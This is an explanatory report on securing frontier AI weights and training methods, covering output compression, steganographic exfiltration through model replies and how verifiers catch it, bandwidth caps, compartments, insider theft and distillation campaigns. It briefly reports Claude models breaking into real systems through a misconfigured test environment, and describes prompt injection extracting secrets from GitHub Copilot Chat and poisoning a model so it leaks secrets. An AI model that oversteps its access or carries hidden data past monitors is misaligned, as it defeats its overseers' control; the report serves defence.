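2. The large model writes a reply inside the enclave.
3. The small model inside reads the reply and calculates, at each point, how likely it thought the next token was.
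4. A technique called arithmetic coding turns those probabilities into a short string of bits. A token that the small model considered 90 percent likely costs about 0.15 bits, one it considered 50 percent likely costs one bit, and one it considered 1 percent likely costs almost seven.
5. The small model outside makes the same predictions and uses the bits to reconstruct the reply exactly.

An uncompressed token takes up about 32 bits. In a small experiment for the Redwood Research post, Fabien Roger compressed text to less than one bit per token, and larger models compressed better. The post describes 0.1 bits, the figure used to calculate the eight billion books, as unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write in ways that the small one can predict. Roger's test was also easier than compressing normal chatbot output, because the large model always chose its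 most likely token, which made its text more predictable.

Researchers have since tried the method on real chatbot conversations. An open model with a small add-on for each subject compressed the text to about 9 percent of its original size, compared with about a third for an ordinary zip program on English text. Prompting the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible shrank answers to math and coding problems to about 3 percent. In the most extreme experiment, a small model drafted an answer, sent the large one ten yes-or-no questions and revised its draft, so only ten bits had to leave. This approach closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests but only 7 to 38 percent on harder ones, so it is not ready for a product.

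Reducing text to 9 percent of its size is enough to protect a model used only internally. The 5,000 employees' 2 GB a day becomes 180 MB, and even a model shrunk 100 times would then take 167 days to leave. It isn't enough for the public service, whose 1 TB a day becomes 90 GB. A copy shrunk 100 times could still leave in eight hours, and one shrunk 16 times in about two days. A thief may be able to shrink the weights more than the defender can shrink the text, so a public service also needs some way to limit how much of its traffic a thief can use.

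### Checking the replies

Greenblatt doubted that a thief could use most of the outgoing traffic. Faking a huge volume of customer requests for weeks would be conspicuous, and a company would soon notice if real customers stopped getting answers. A careful thief would have to hide data inside genuine replies, a technique called steganography. If "big" and "large" both fit a sentence, choosing "big" can encode a 1 and "large" a 0. The customer sees a normal answer, while an accomplice who also receives it reads off the bits.

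Simple filters don't catch data hidden in word choice. Software can look for long strings of digits or flag text that a language model rates as unlikely, but a thief who chooses only between plausible words triggers neither check.

Rinberg and colleagues use the fact that a language model's output can be recomputed. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one using numbers generated from a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can work out which token should have come next. If the server sent a different one, either something went wrong or someone interfered.

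In this design, a separate verification server repeats the calculation on its own hardware and software, so an intruder on the main servers can't tamper with the check. It can process the whole finished reply at once instead of generating it token by token, which typically gives three to ten times the throughput. The company can also buy fast, complicated machines for serving customers and keep the checking machines simple and easy to secure.

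Small rounding differences between chips can lead an honest server to pick a different token from the verifier when two tokens are almost tied. The researchers therefore estimate how likely each token is to have come from an honest server, given that noise, and flag those that are too unlikely. To avoid an alarm, a thief can then hide data only in the few places where an honest server might have picked a different token.

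The method was tested on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, a thief trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to carry out stolen weights. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The same percentage, applied to the 3 TB model behind the public service, would let a thief copy out 5 GB a day. Stealing the full model would then take 600 days, a version compressed 16-fold about 38 days, and one compressed 100-fold six days. This is a large improvement over 43 minutes, but six days is still a short time to discover a state's operation.

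The paper gives a false alarm rate below 1 percent in its abstract and 0.01 percent in its introduction, up to a hundredfold difference in how many honest outputs staff would have to investigate. Frontier models are probably much larger than the ones tested. The check also assumes that the model is honest. If someone had trained it to spell out its own weights in its replies, the verifier would reproduce those replies and find nothing wrong. The verifier also needs its own copy of the weights, so it has to be inside the enclave.

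The 200-fold slowdown applies only to a thief who tries to avoid detection. A thief willing to set off the alarm could send everything at full speed. At 1 TB a day, about 42 GB leaves in an hour, which is more than the size of a copy of the weights compressed 100-fold. A public service therefore needs software that cuts the link within minutes, and the company has to accept that false alarms will sometimes take its product offline. Under a 2 GB daily cap, only about 80 MB leaves in an hour, so people have time to investigate before they act.

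Cryptographic proofs could in principle provide stronger evidence that a reply came from the right model. Rinberg and colleagues report that generating these proofs takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of the Llama 2 generation. At 300 seconds per token, a 500-token reply would take almost two days to prove.

Greenblatt also suggests regularly shuffling the order of the neurons in a network to hinder a thief who steals the weights slowly. The order is arbitrary, so software can change it without changing the model's answers. Pieces of the weights stolen before and after a shuffle won't fit together unless the thief also works out the new order.

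A version of output checking is already in use. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety commitments, describes a plan to sign outputs so the company can trace them to a specific set of weights. The plan was mainly meant to catch attackers who alter a model after training, rather than those who steal it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that a prototype was running on its production systems and that the company had found one harmless, extremely rare glitch by signing all internal token traffic. It also planned to run inference in isolated environments soon, though five months earlier it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

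### Testing the cap

The SL5 draft lists bandwidth accounting among the extra measures that should accompany the cap. This means comparing the metered traffic with what the company's own software reports sending. Suppose Calder's meters show 400 MB one day and its logs account for 385 MB. The other 15 MB may come from retransmissions or a forgotten monitoring tool. But an unexplained 15 MB a day adds up to more than 5 GB over a year, so someone should find the source while the amount is still small.

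Exfiltration tests then show whether the limit holds against people who are trying to beat it. The dummy file that Calder planted tests for forgotten routes, while the cap needs its own exercises:

- Testers take over a server inside and send random data as fast as they can, to check that the link stays at the cap and that all the meters agree.
- They alter an inference server so that it hides a known message in its replies, and record how much gets out before the verifier raises an alarm and someone responds.
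- They spread a slow leak over many servers and several weeks.
- They phone the network team, pose as an executive and ask for a temporary increase.

Calder should record how many bytes escape in each test and compare that with the smallest copy of the weights worth stealing. Its 2 TB flagship model would be 20 GB if compressed 100-fold, so losing 50 MB before the alarm goes off is a good result for the weights. Calder needs separate tests for decryption keys, because 50 MB is far more than enough to hold one.

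Regular tests matter because an open boundary may go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet.

### What gets past a cap

Capping how much data can leave over a cable doesn't stop someone from carrying it out on a drive. Memory cards the size of a fingernail now hold 2 TB, so two could carry the full 3 TB model, and a compressed copy would easily fit on one. Greenblatt proposes that nothing except people should ever leave the data center, and that guards should search and scan them on the way out. He would also have staff work in groups of five who watch each other. Metal detectors miss some kinds of storage, but few people need to go in once the machines are running, so thorough searches might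 be practical.

The SL5 draft can't be quite as strict, because it uses encrypted drives for any transfer too big for the link. Each approved drive is in effect a large, temporary increase in the cap. Taking out one 3 TB drive a week moves as much data as a link carrying about 430 GB a day. The company should therefore count the data on every drive in the same total as network traffic, and have two people confirm what is on the drive before it leaves.

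Thieves can also attack the building, by drilling through a wall or, in one of Greenblatt's examples, by hiding a small robot inside during construction that later tunnels out with the data. He still considers a cap a big win if it forces them to try this. Breaking into a building puts agents at risk of arrest, and a state can't do it from abroad.

Keys and descriptions of research methods are small enough to pass through any workable cap. An intruder could also use the company's own chips to train a small imitation of the model and send that out. Greenblatt thinks that this would be hard to hide, because it would occupy many chips for a long time, and that a thief with enough chips elsewhere would gain little from it.

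A thief may also want to use the model without stealing it. The cap of 2 GB a day limits this to about 500 million tokens of uncompressed text, which is still a lot for one intruder. At one bit per token, 2 GB holds 16 billion tokens, so a company that compresses its replies should lower the cap by the same factor. It also needs to match every request to an approved user, since an intruder's questions can look just like a researcher's.

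## Keeping research methods secret when people carry them

A cap on outgoing data does little to protect Calder's training recipe, which is only a few megabytes and is stored outside the enclave. The 60 people who use it every day have parts of it in the code on their workstations, in slides and chat messages, and in their heads. RAND's ban on keeping weights on laptops prevents every attack that starts with a stolen laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have no such rule for insights, because they think completely isolating insights would be extremely difficult and perhaps infeasible. They rely mainly on compartments, so that no single employee or computer holds all the knowledge.

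### What a thief gains

The eight-month halving time gives a rough idea of how much secret methods are worth. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million to train with today's methods would have cost about $280 million with last year's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite a November 2025 paper and put the gain at about threefold a year, so the newer estimate is nearly the same. Both estimates cover the years before AI did much of the research, and progress may be faster now.

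These figures probably overstate the value of a single theft, because they measure the progress of the whole field, much of it published, and a thief gains only what one company discovered and kept secret.

The RAND team cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Public reports suggested that its V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

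### What RAND's experts worried about

RAND's study of insights had 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely. They judged which attackers could carry out each method of theft and which defenses would stop them. The researchers turned these judgments into scores and adjusted the security levels where the attackers seemed to have the advantage.

The resulting list has 44 methods of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took 38 of them from the 2024 report on weights and added six that matter mainly for insights:

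- watching or listening from outside the building;
- hiding microphones or cameras inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- learning secrets from former employees;
- elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

Only the last of these requires any skill with computers. Reading screens is especially easy. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers saw sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

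The experts were most concerned about human sources, a category that covers bribery, blackmail, seduction, elicitation and placing a trained agent in a job. Only three of the 20 experts specialized in this area, so the group was not simply promoting its own field. However, only one listed AI research, so the group was poorly placed to judge how much secrecy a research team can tolerate.

The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mostly because of the defender's mistakes, which a company should probably fix before it pays for shielded rooms.

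### How compartments get stricter

A company first has to decide how to divide its research into compartments, and each additional boundary slows the research down. It could separate new model architectures from data processing, or general improvements from techniques that make a model dangerous in a particular way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest setting the boundaries according to who needs access and what form the knowledge takes, with tighter limits on insights that work across many kinds of models or will stay valuable for a long time.

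ISL2 relies on managers to keep research methods secret. Teams share sensitive results only with colleagues who need them, and anyone who wants wider access has to justify it. When employees leave, the company cancels their access, collects their devices and has them confirm that they have returned or deleted any company data in their personal accounts.

ISL3 formalizes these habits. Each compartment has a written definition, a list of authorized people and a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. Members sign a confidentiality agreement specific to that compartment. Software enforces the list and logs every transfer between compartments, and the company bans personal devices for this work.

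The software that launches jobs can also assemble the parts of a recipe only when a job needs them, then remove access to the assembled version. A training run could then use the full recipe without leaving a complete copy where people can read it. In a tiered design, the enclave that holds the weights is the natural place to do this. Each team would send in its own part, and the software would combine the parts only there.

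At ISL4, every compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who gains full control of one team's servers still can't read another team's files. The operating system marks sensitive files, and any copies or documents made from them, and blocks unauthorized exports. Staff are searched on the way out and must take vacations, partly because a temporary replacement may notice something wrong. The company can also set canary traps by giving each team a slightly different version of a document, such as one with a small change to a training setting. If a version turns up outside, the company knows which team leaked it.

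At ISL5, the most sensitive compartments have separate shielded buildings and, where possible, separate suppliers. Staff work in only one compartment and must wait out a cooling-off period before moving to another. Data moves between buildings on physical media under a two-person rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working in two compartments particularly hard to apply to AI, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company would also need several enclaves for its methods, besides the one for its weights.

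### One question for another team

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow a single request through all the levels at a fictional company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has a secret recipe that needs much less computing power than rivals' methods. Dr. Chen, on a separate team that prepares training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data so she can decide which data to prioritize.

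| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | Route | What a thief gets from her account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No security program | The full recipe, which she saves on her laptop | One message in a chat channel that dozens of people can see | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | The full recipe, which she reads in the training team's files | One message on a logged company system | The recipe and every other team's insights |
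| ISL2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who decides what to share | The summary and her own team's work |
| ISL3 | A summary without the recipe's techniques or settings | The compartment's owner approves it, a member writes it, and a logged channel delivers it | The summary and her own team's work; repeated requests to other teams raise an alarm |
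| ISL4 | The same summary, with a hidden marker that identifies her copy | Two people approve it, and staff re-encrypt it on a special transfer system | The same, but the system restricts exports and leaked copies point back to her |
| ISL5 | The same kind of summary, on a physical drive | An administrative office forwards the request, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over | The same, but the thief first has to get into her team's isolated facility |

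Moving from ISL1 to ISL2 causes the largest drop in what a thief can get from Dr. Chen's account, and this step also costs the least. She receives almost the same information at every level from ISL2 upward. The higher levels mainly make the boundary harder to break for someone who does more than steal her password. At ISL2, a hacker with administrator privileges could probably open the training team's files, and a persuasive colleague might talk the team lead into sharing more. Separate keys and mandatory approvals at the higher levels make both much harder.

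The scenario doesn't include how long each route takes. If an answer takes a day at ISL3 and a week at ISL5, four questions, each raised by the previous answer, would take four days at ISL3 and four weeks at ISL5. Dr. Chen also knows exactly what to ask, but researchers often learn useful things from a colleague's work that they wouldn't have thought to ask about, and compartments prevent this.

A summary that answers one question about the data reveals little, but twenty such summaries about different mixtures might let a thief work out much of the recipe. The compartment's owner should therefore track everything each team has received instead of judging each request separately.

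### Can a company keep secrets that its staff remember?

Many people in AI doubt that isolation can keep research methods secret. Researchers change jobs often, and they remember what worked when they move to a rival. California, home to many of the leading companies, largely refuses to enforce agreements that ban employees from joining competitors. Other methods spread through published papers, or because rivals find them independently. DeepSeek, for example, owed its success at least partly to its own algorithmic innovations. On this view, isolating methods is sure to burden everyone inside the enclave and only delays leaks that will happen anyway. Strongly emphasizing secrecy could also give companies an excuse to tell the public less about their models.

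Supporters of stricter security reply that military and intelligence organizations keep secrets well enough when their staff understand why secrecy matters, as the Israeli military's programmers mostly do. They also distinguish an idea from the details that make it work. A rival may know that a company uses a certain architecture and still need months to find the right settings.

The military comparison has limits because a soldier who takes classified knowledge to another country commits a serious crime, while an AI researcher can legally join a competitor, usually for higher pay. A confidentiality agreement still applies, but the former employer may never learn what the researcher said in a design meeting at the new company. ISL5 would involve people with government clearances, but they could still resign.

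But a company only has to keep a method secret until rivals would have found an equivalent, and dividing the method into compartments can make it more likely to succeed. Suppose 15 percent of the 60 people who know Calder's recipe leave each year, which is nine people, or about one every six weeks. If everyone knows the whole recipe, the first to join a rival could take all of it. If Calder divides the recipe into five parts and each person knows only one, a rival needs to hire at least five of them to get the whole recipe. If the nine who leave in a year spread evenly among three competitors, each competitor would get at most three parts.

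A rival could defeat this scheme by recruiting from every team, but it would have to know whom to hire, and Calder would probably notice. Compartments do less to protect an insight that fits in one sentence, because it can't be divided. Calder can only limit how many people know such an insight and hope that it loses its value before one of them leaves.

It therefore seems reasonable to protect the details of recent methods without trying to keep general ideas secret for long. The concern about transparency is a good reason to decide case by case what to publish. For example, a company can disclose how it tests its models for danger without revealing how it trains them.

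### What employees and spies have stolen

The best-documented recent theft from an AI company involved engineering documents. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages from the company's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, and its network cards. Meanwhile, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told investors he would build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. He saved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

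A weights-only enclave would not have stopped him, because these documents would have been outside it. An outbound cap would not have stopped him either. At 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages come to 200 MB, a tenth of a 2 GB daily cap. Isolating the whole research network would have blocked the upload, since his account was on the internet. The ISL3 measures might also have blocked it, since they include software that looks for sensitive files leaving the network and a block on copying them to unapproved cloud storage. Compartments would probably have reduced how much he took, because he took secrets about several systems.

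The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet the copying went on for almost a year. The case also gives some support to the view that details matter more than ideas, because Ding had worked at Google since 2019 and still thought it worth copying 2,000 pages.

The courts offered limited protection. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He was sentenced to one year in prison minus a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced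 to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The sentence came more than four years after the first uploads. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, and he is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Insiders also steal secrets from defense companies. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a Southern California company, transferred more than 3,600 files and pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said the technologies would help the US government detect missile launches and help its fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong received 46 months in prison, almost four times Ding's sentence. An isolated network with searches at the exit would have made it much harder to take that many files, but having a military customer doesn't guarantee that a company has those protections.

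Physical isolation is least effective against people who already have access. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for money, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency out of ideology. Montes avoided taking documents out of the office by memorizing them and typing them up at home. Walls, searches and caps on outgoing data could not have prevented this. Compartments could have limited what she saw, but she did serious damage even though her agency used them.

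An enclosure works much better against outside eavesdroppers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how Australian agents in 2004 posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a hidden microphone, which American intelligence officers did not find until 1952. A company that vets its builders, inspects everything that enters and shields the room from radio signals would have a good chance of stopping both operations.

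These cases can't show how often secrets stay secret, because they leave out spies who were never caught and the many employees who kept quiet. They do suggest that companies should expect two threats. An employee who copies files leaves traces that software can look for, and can be stopped without an enclave. Someone who memorizes a method leaves almost no traces, so a company mostly has to limit how much any one person learns.

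### AI assistants that know too much

A coding assistant can undo a company's compartments if it has wider access than the people using it. Suppose Calder gives an assistant access to all the company's code so that it can make better suggestions. An engineer who can't open the training team's files asks for help with a slow training program, and the assistant suggests the team's secret method, even though nobody has broken into anything.

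Outsiders can also exploit these tools. In 2025 researchers showed they could extract source code and passwords from private projects by hiding instructions in text that GitHub Copilot Chat reads, a technique called prompt injection.

The remedy depends on how the assistant gets the secret. If it looks up files to answer questions, Calder can make it search only files the user may open. If it learned the secret in training, restricting file access does not help, and the model may reveal the method to anyone who asks in the right way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want companies at ISL2 and above to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model within the same security boundary. At ISL4, they would also ban external cloud-based AI coding assistants.

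Fortune (2026) describes the same problem at intelligence agencies, which share secrets only with people who need to know them. An assistant has to learn enough to do its job, but the more it learns, the more it could reveal to people who shouldn't have the information. This problem will probably get worse for AI companies as their models do more of the research. If Calder's flagship writes most of the experiments, it may need access to every part of the recipe, and 300 researchers can ask it questions. Calder could train a separate version for each compartment, but every version adds another copy of the weights to protect. Limiting what the model can look up for each user would be cheaper, but it works only if Calder hasn't trained the model on the secrets.

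Calder can test its assistants with a version of the canary trap, putting a made-up technique with a distinctive name in one compartment and having people without access to that compartment ask the assistants about related problems. If the name comes up in an answer, the boundary has failed.

### Requests and assessments

Unusual requests may be the earliest sign of an insider collecting secrets. At ISL3, monitoring software flags a first transfer between two compartments, as it did with Dr. Chen, and repeated copying from several compartments to one place. If each of Calder's 300 researchers made one request to another team every month, reviewers would see about 14 per working day, few enough to read. They should look for people whose questions don't fit their work, or who ask many small questions about the same method. A research manager who coordinates several teams will look suspicious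 by this standard, so reviewers also need to know what people's jobs involve.

The software can't monitor conversations over lunch. Friends on different teams may, without meaning any harm, tell each other more in ten minutes than Dr. Chen learned from her summary. Training helps if it gives staff concrete examples of what they may discuss, because researchers often don't recognize which details count as secret.

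Finally, the company needs people from outside each compartment to test it. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for a separate independent assessment of every compartment. The assessors look for incorrect settings, forgotten ways in and routine work that carries secrets across the boundary, then check again after the company fixes the problems. Calder could also have them pose as curious academics at a conference and see whether any employees reveal the made-up technique. It should use different assessors for different compartments where it can, since a team that tested them all would know every compartment's weaknesses.

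## Releasing the model and admitting outsiders

Calder's enclave would be easiest to defend if nobody outside the company used the flagship, but Calder has to earn money from it, and customers want fast answers at any hour. A company with a popular model therefore runs copies of the weights in many data centers, so that it has enough chips for busy periods and a fallback if one site fails. Each copy is connected, at least indirectly, to the internet.

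Nevo warned that nobody can reliably connect a system to the internet and know its weights are safe, and this applies to every one of these copies. In AI Frontiers, he contrasted AI with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. There is no comparable evidence that a model can answer strangers' questions without revealing its weights.

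### Alternatives to ordinary sale

A company that doesn't want its best weights in dozens of data centers has four main options.

| Option | Copies of the strongest weights | What can leak | Revenue lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the model for internal use | One or two, in enclaves | Answers that staff see | All sales of that model |
| Release a smaller model trained on its answers | One or two, in enclaves | The smaller model's weights, and some of the flagship's abilities | Customers who would pay more for the best |
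| Serve it from enclaves through a narrow gateway | One per enclave | Answers, which customers can train on | Most high-volume customers |
| Place copies with governments or partners | One more per partner | The full weights, if the partner's security fails | Little, and it may bring new contracts |

Suppose the flagship would earn Calder $40 million a month if released. Keeping it internal for four months, roughly the time before a free equivalent appears, would cost $160 million, and some customers would move to a rival. The delay is easiest to justify if the flagship is valuable mainly for speeding up Calder's own research.

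AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller ones for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. Calder's existing 30 GB model is no better than free ones, so Calder would have to train a mid-sized model of, say, 300 GB. If that model earned 60 percent as much as the flagship, Calder would give up $16 million a month. Copies of the new model would be in ordinary data centers, and Calder should expect that a determined state could steal them.

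A gateway is a single guarded connection through which approved customers send requests and receive answers. It keeps the weights enclosed, but the cap on outbound data limits sales. At 2 GB a day, or about 500 million uncompressed tokens, Calder would earn about $4.6 million a year if it charged $25 per million tokens. Compressing the replies to 9 percent of their size would raise that to about $50 million. Without a cap, it could earn $480 million. Charging for reading prompts would add some revenue, since the cap doesn't count prompts. A gateway therefore suits customers for whom short answers are valuable, such as a drug company that wants a ranked list of molecules.

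Customers' security matters too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI access keys from its software vendors, then used one key for about three weeks in attacks on other organizations. Such misuse is easier to notice on a gateway with thirty customers than on a public service with millions.

Calder could sell the mid-sized model to everyone and offer the flagship through the gateway to a few vetted customers. That seems better than choosing only enclosure or only sale, as long as the mid-sized model is good enough for its sales to pay for the next training run.

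### What customers can learn from the answers

Rivals can also distill a company's model without permission, using the answers they receive as customers. The imitation has its own weights, and perhaps a different architecture, and it learns only the abilities that the answers demonstrate. AI Frontiers is therefore a little misleading when it describes distillation as a way to partly reconstruct a model's weights. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those the company trained it to refuse to use.

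Queries can sometimes reveal real weights too. Researchers extracted entire chunks of one of OpenAI's models just by querying it, according to AI Frontiers. The last layer of a language model is the most exposed because it turns the model's internal calculations directly into a score for each possible next token. Customers who are shown precise scores can work backward from them to that layer. Earlier layers are much harder to recover because their effects pass through many more steps.

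In a model with the dimensions of GPT-3, the last layer contains about 600 million of the 175 billion weights, or a third of one percent. A rival who recovers it learns something about the model's design but doesn't get a working copy. Physical isolation doesn't protect against this, because the information leaves in legitimate answers. A company can defend against it by showing customers fewer or less precise scores.

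### The distillation campaigns

OpenAI suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's o1 model to build R1. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google's threat intelligence group reported similar attempts against Gemini, according to the online forum Just Security.

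Alibaba's campaign was larger. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September the figure attributed to Alibaba had reached 151 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. The two figures probably overlap. Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi, according to ThePrint.

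Also in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an earlier version of the model that now leads the open-weight rankings. The companies send their requests through resellers known as transfer stations, which disguise where the requests came from. China has dismissed the accusations, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

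The evidence that these campaigns took place is fairly strong. Anthropic says data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It is less clear how much the campaigns contributed to Chinese models. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but 150,000 exchanges contain far less text than the trillions of words used to train a model from scratch, even if good examples of reasoning are much more useful than ordinary web text.

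The agencies' list of models also has problems. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later that year, months after R1. The models it lists as distilled by Moonshot include one that OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, cautions that the exchange counts are allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. It adds that benchmark scores can't separate China's own engineering gains from the effects of distillation. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The title of Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) indicates that American technology companies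 disagree about the issue.

### What an enclave can do about distillation

An enclave protects against distillation only to the extent that it restricts who can use the model. If the average answer in the February campaigns was 1,000 tokens long, all 16 million answers came to about 64 GB, or 6 percent of the daily output of a public service sending 1 TB a day. A cap loose enough for such a service would not have stopped them. At 2 GB a day, the same campaigns would need at least a month, even if the distillers had the link to themselves. Compressing the replies, which raises Calder's revenue, would help distillers just as much by shortening that to three days.

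Keeping the flagship for internal use would stop customers from distilling it and delay any distillation campaign. The delay could matter because MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Once a model is on sale, the company loses control of the answers its customers have saved. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), some labs bought transcripts from resellers or quietly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers the trade in other people's conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

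The remaining defenses belong on the public service, outside the enclave. Checking accounts individually reveals little. Alibaba's 25,000 accounts each averaged about 26 exchanges a day over the 45 days of the spring campaign, about what a busy office worker might send. Anthropic looks for coordination, such as hundreds of accounts that send variations of the same prompt or share payment methods. It also shares its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers, since a banned network can move to another service.

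The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that they make worse training data. This could harm genuine customers. Suppose a service has ten million accounts, 25,000 of them fake, and its detector wrongly flags one genuine account in 200. The service would give altered answers to about 50,000 genuine customers, twice the number of fake accounts, and those customers would have no way to know. Limiting an account's volume or asking for proof of identity seems a better first response, because a genuine customer can complain.

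### Partners who leak and evaluators who need access

Some outsiders need more than the model's answers. A business partner may want to build a product around the model, and an independent evaluator may need to examine how it works inside. Sharing models with outsiders led to two early leaks. In 2023 Meta planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but the weights appeared on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement. In January 2024 a 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral leaked, apparently through an employee at one of the few companies Mistral had shared it with.

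Both cases motivated a proposal by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford. They expected companies to respond to such leaks by giving outsiders only API access, perhaps with strict limits on queries. That would prevent leaks of weights but make audits worse, because evaluators who see only answers have to guess which prompts might expose a problem. Access to the weights lets them compute how each part of the model contributes to an answer, and most interpretability research is almost impossible without it.

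Volkov and colleagues propose secure reading rooms modeled on SCIFs. Evaluators would hand in their phones and belongings, work freely with the full model inside a shielded and guarded room, and leave without any paper or storage devices. The rooms could be in AI hubs or universities, some of which already have SCIFs, and academics could use them to study frontier models that they couldn't afford to run. The proposal leaves open how much slower evaluators would work there, with suggested figures from 20 percent to a factor of ten.

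Volkov and colleagues' cheaper alternative is a locked-down laptop with no USB ports or external display that only connects its user to the company's research system. The weights stay in the data center, and the company can lock the laptop remotely if the user behaves oddly. They reason that a person can take out only what they can read or type. However, someone who could display patterns of their own choosing and film the screen might record several megabytes a second, enough to copy a frontier model in days. The company would have to restrict what the remote session can show and count that data toward the outbound cap.

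Neither measure fits the two leaks very well. Meta wanted to reach more researchers than a few guarded rooms could serve, and Mistral's partners were developing applications, which would be hard to do in a reading room. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the leaks didn't come from audits. For partners like Mistral's, a gateway would usually be enough. If a partner needs the weights themselves, the company can slightly alter each partner's copy, like the canary traps it uses for documents, so that a leaked file can be traced to its source.

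The reading room suits a small number of evaluators who need deep access, and it could be part of a tiered design. At Calder, the evaluators' tools would come in through the staging area, and the evaluators would work beside the enclave on a copy of the flagship. This would conflict with two rules in the SL5 draft. The draft bans interactive coding next to the weights, which is how evaluators explore a model, so Calder would need a separate machine for them with no outbound link. It also requires a top-level clearance or an escort, and evaluators would not be very independent if their host watched everything they typed.

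Before the evaluators leave, Calder would also want to check their notes for secrets, and it could use that check to suppress embarrassing findings. The two sides could agree beforehand on what the evaluators may always publish, including their overall conclusions and whether Calder removed anything. An outside arbiter with clearance could settle disputes.

There is little public evidence that evaluators have worked this way on a leading company's weights. Governments are the most likely to get such access first. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the National Security Agency was taking a key role in the US government's new voluntary testing program, though its deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. "Access" can mean anything from a login to a copy of the weights. If the agency only needs to query a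 model, it can do so through the enclave's gateway.

### Copies on government systems

The best-documented case of a company placing frontier weights with a government is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 the laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

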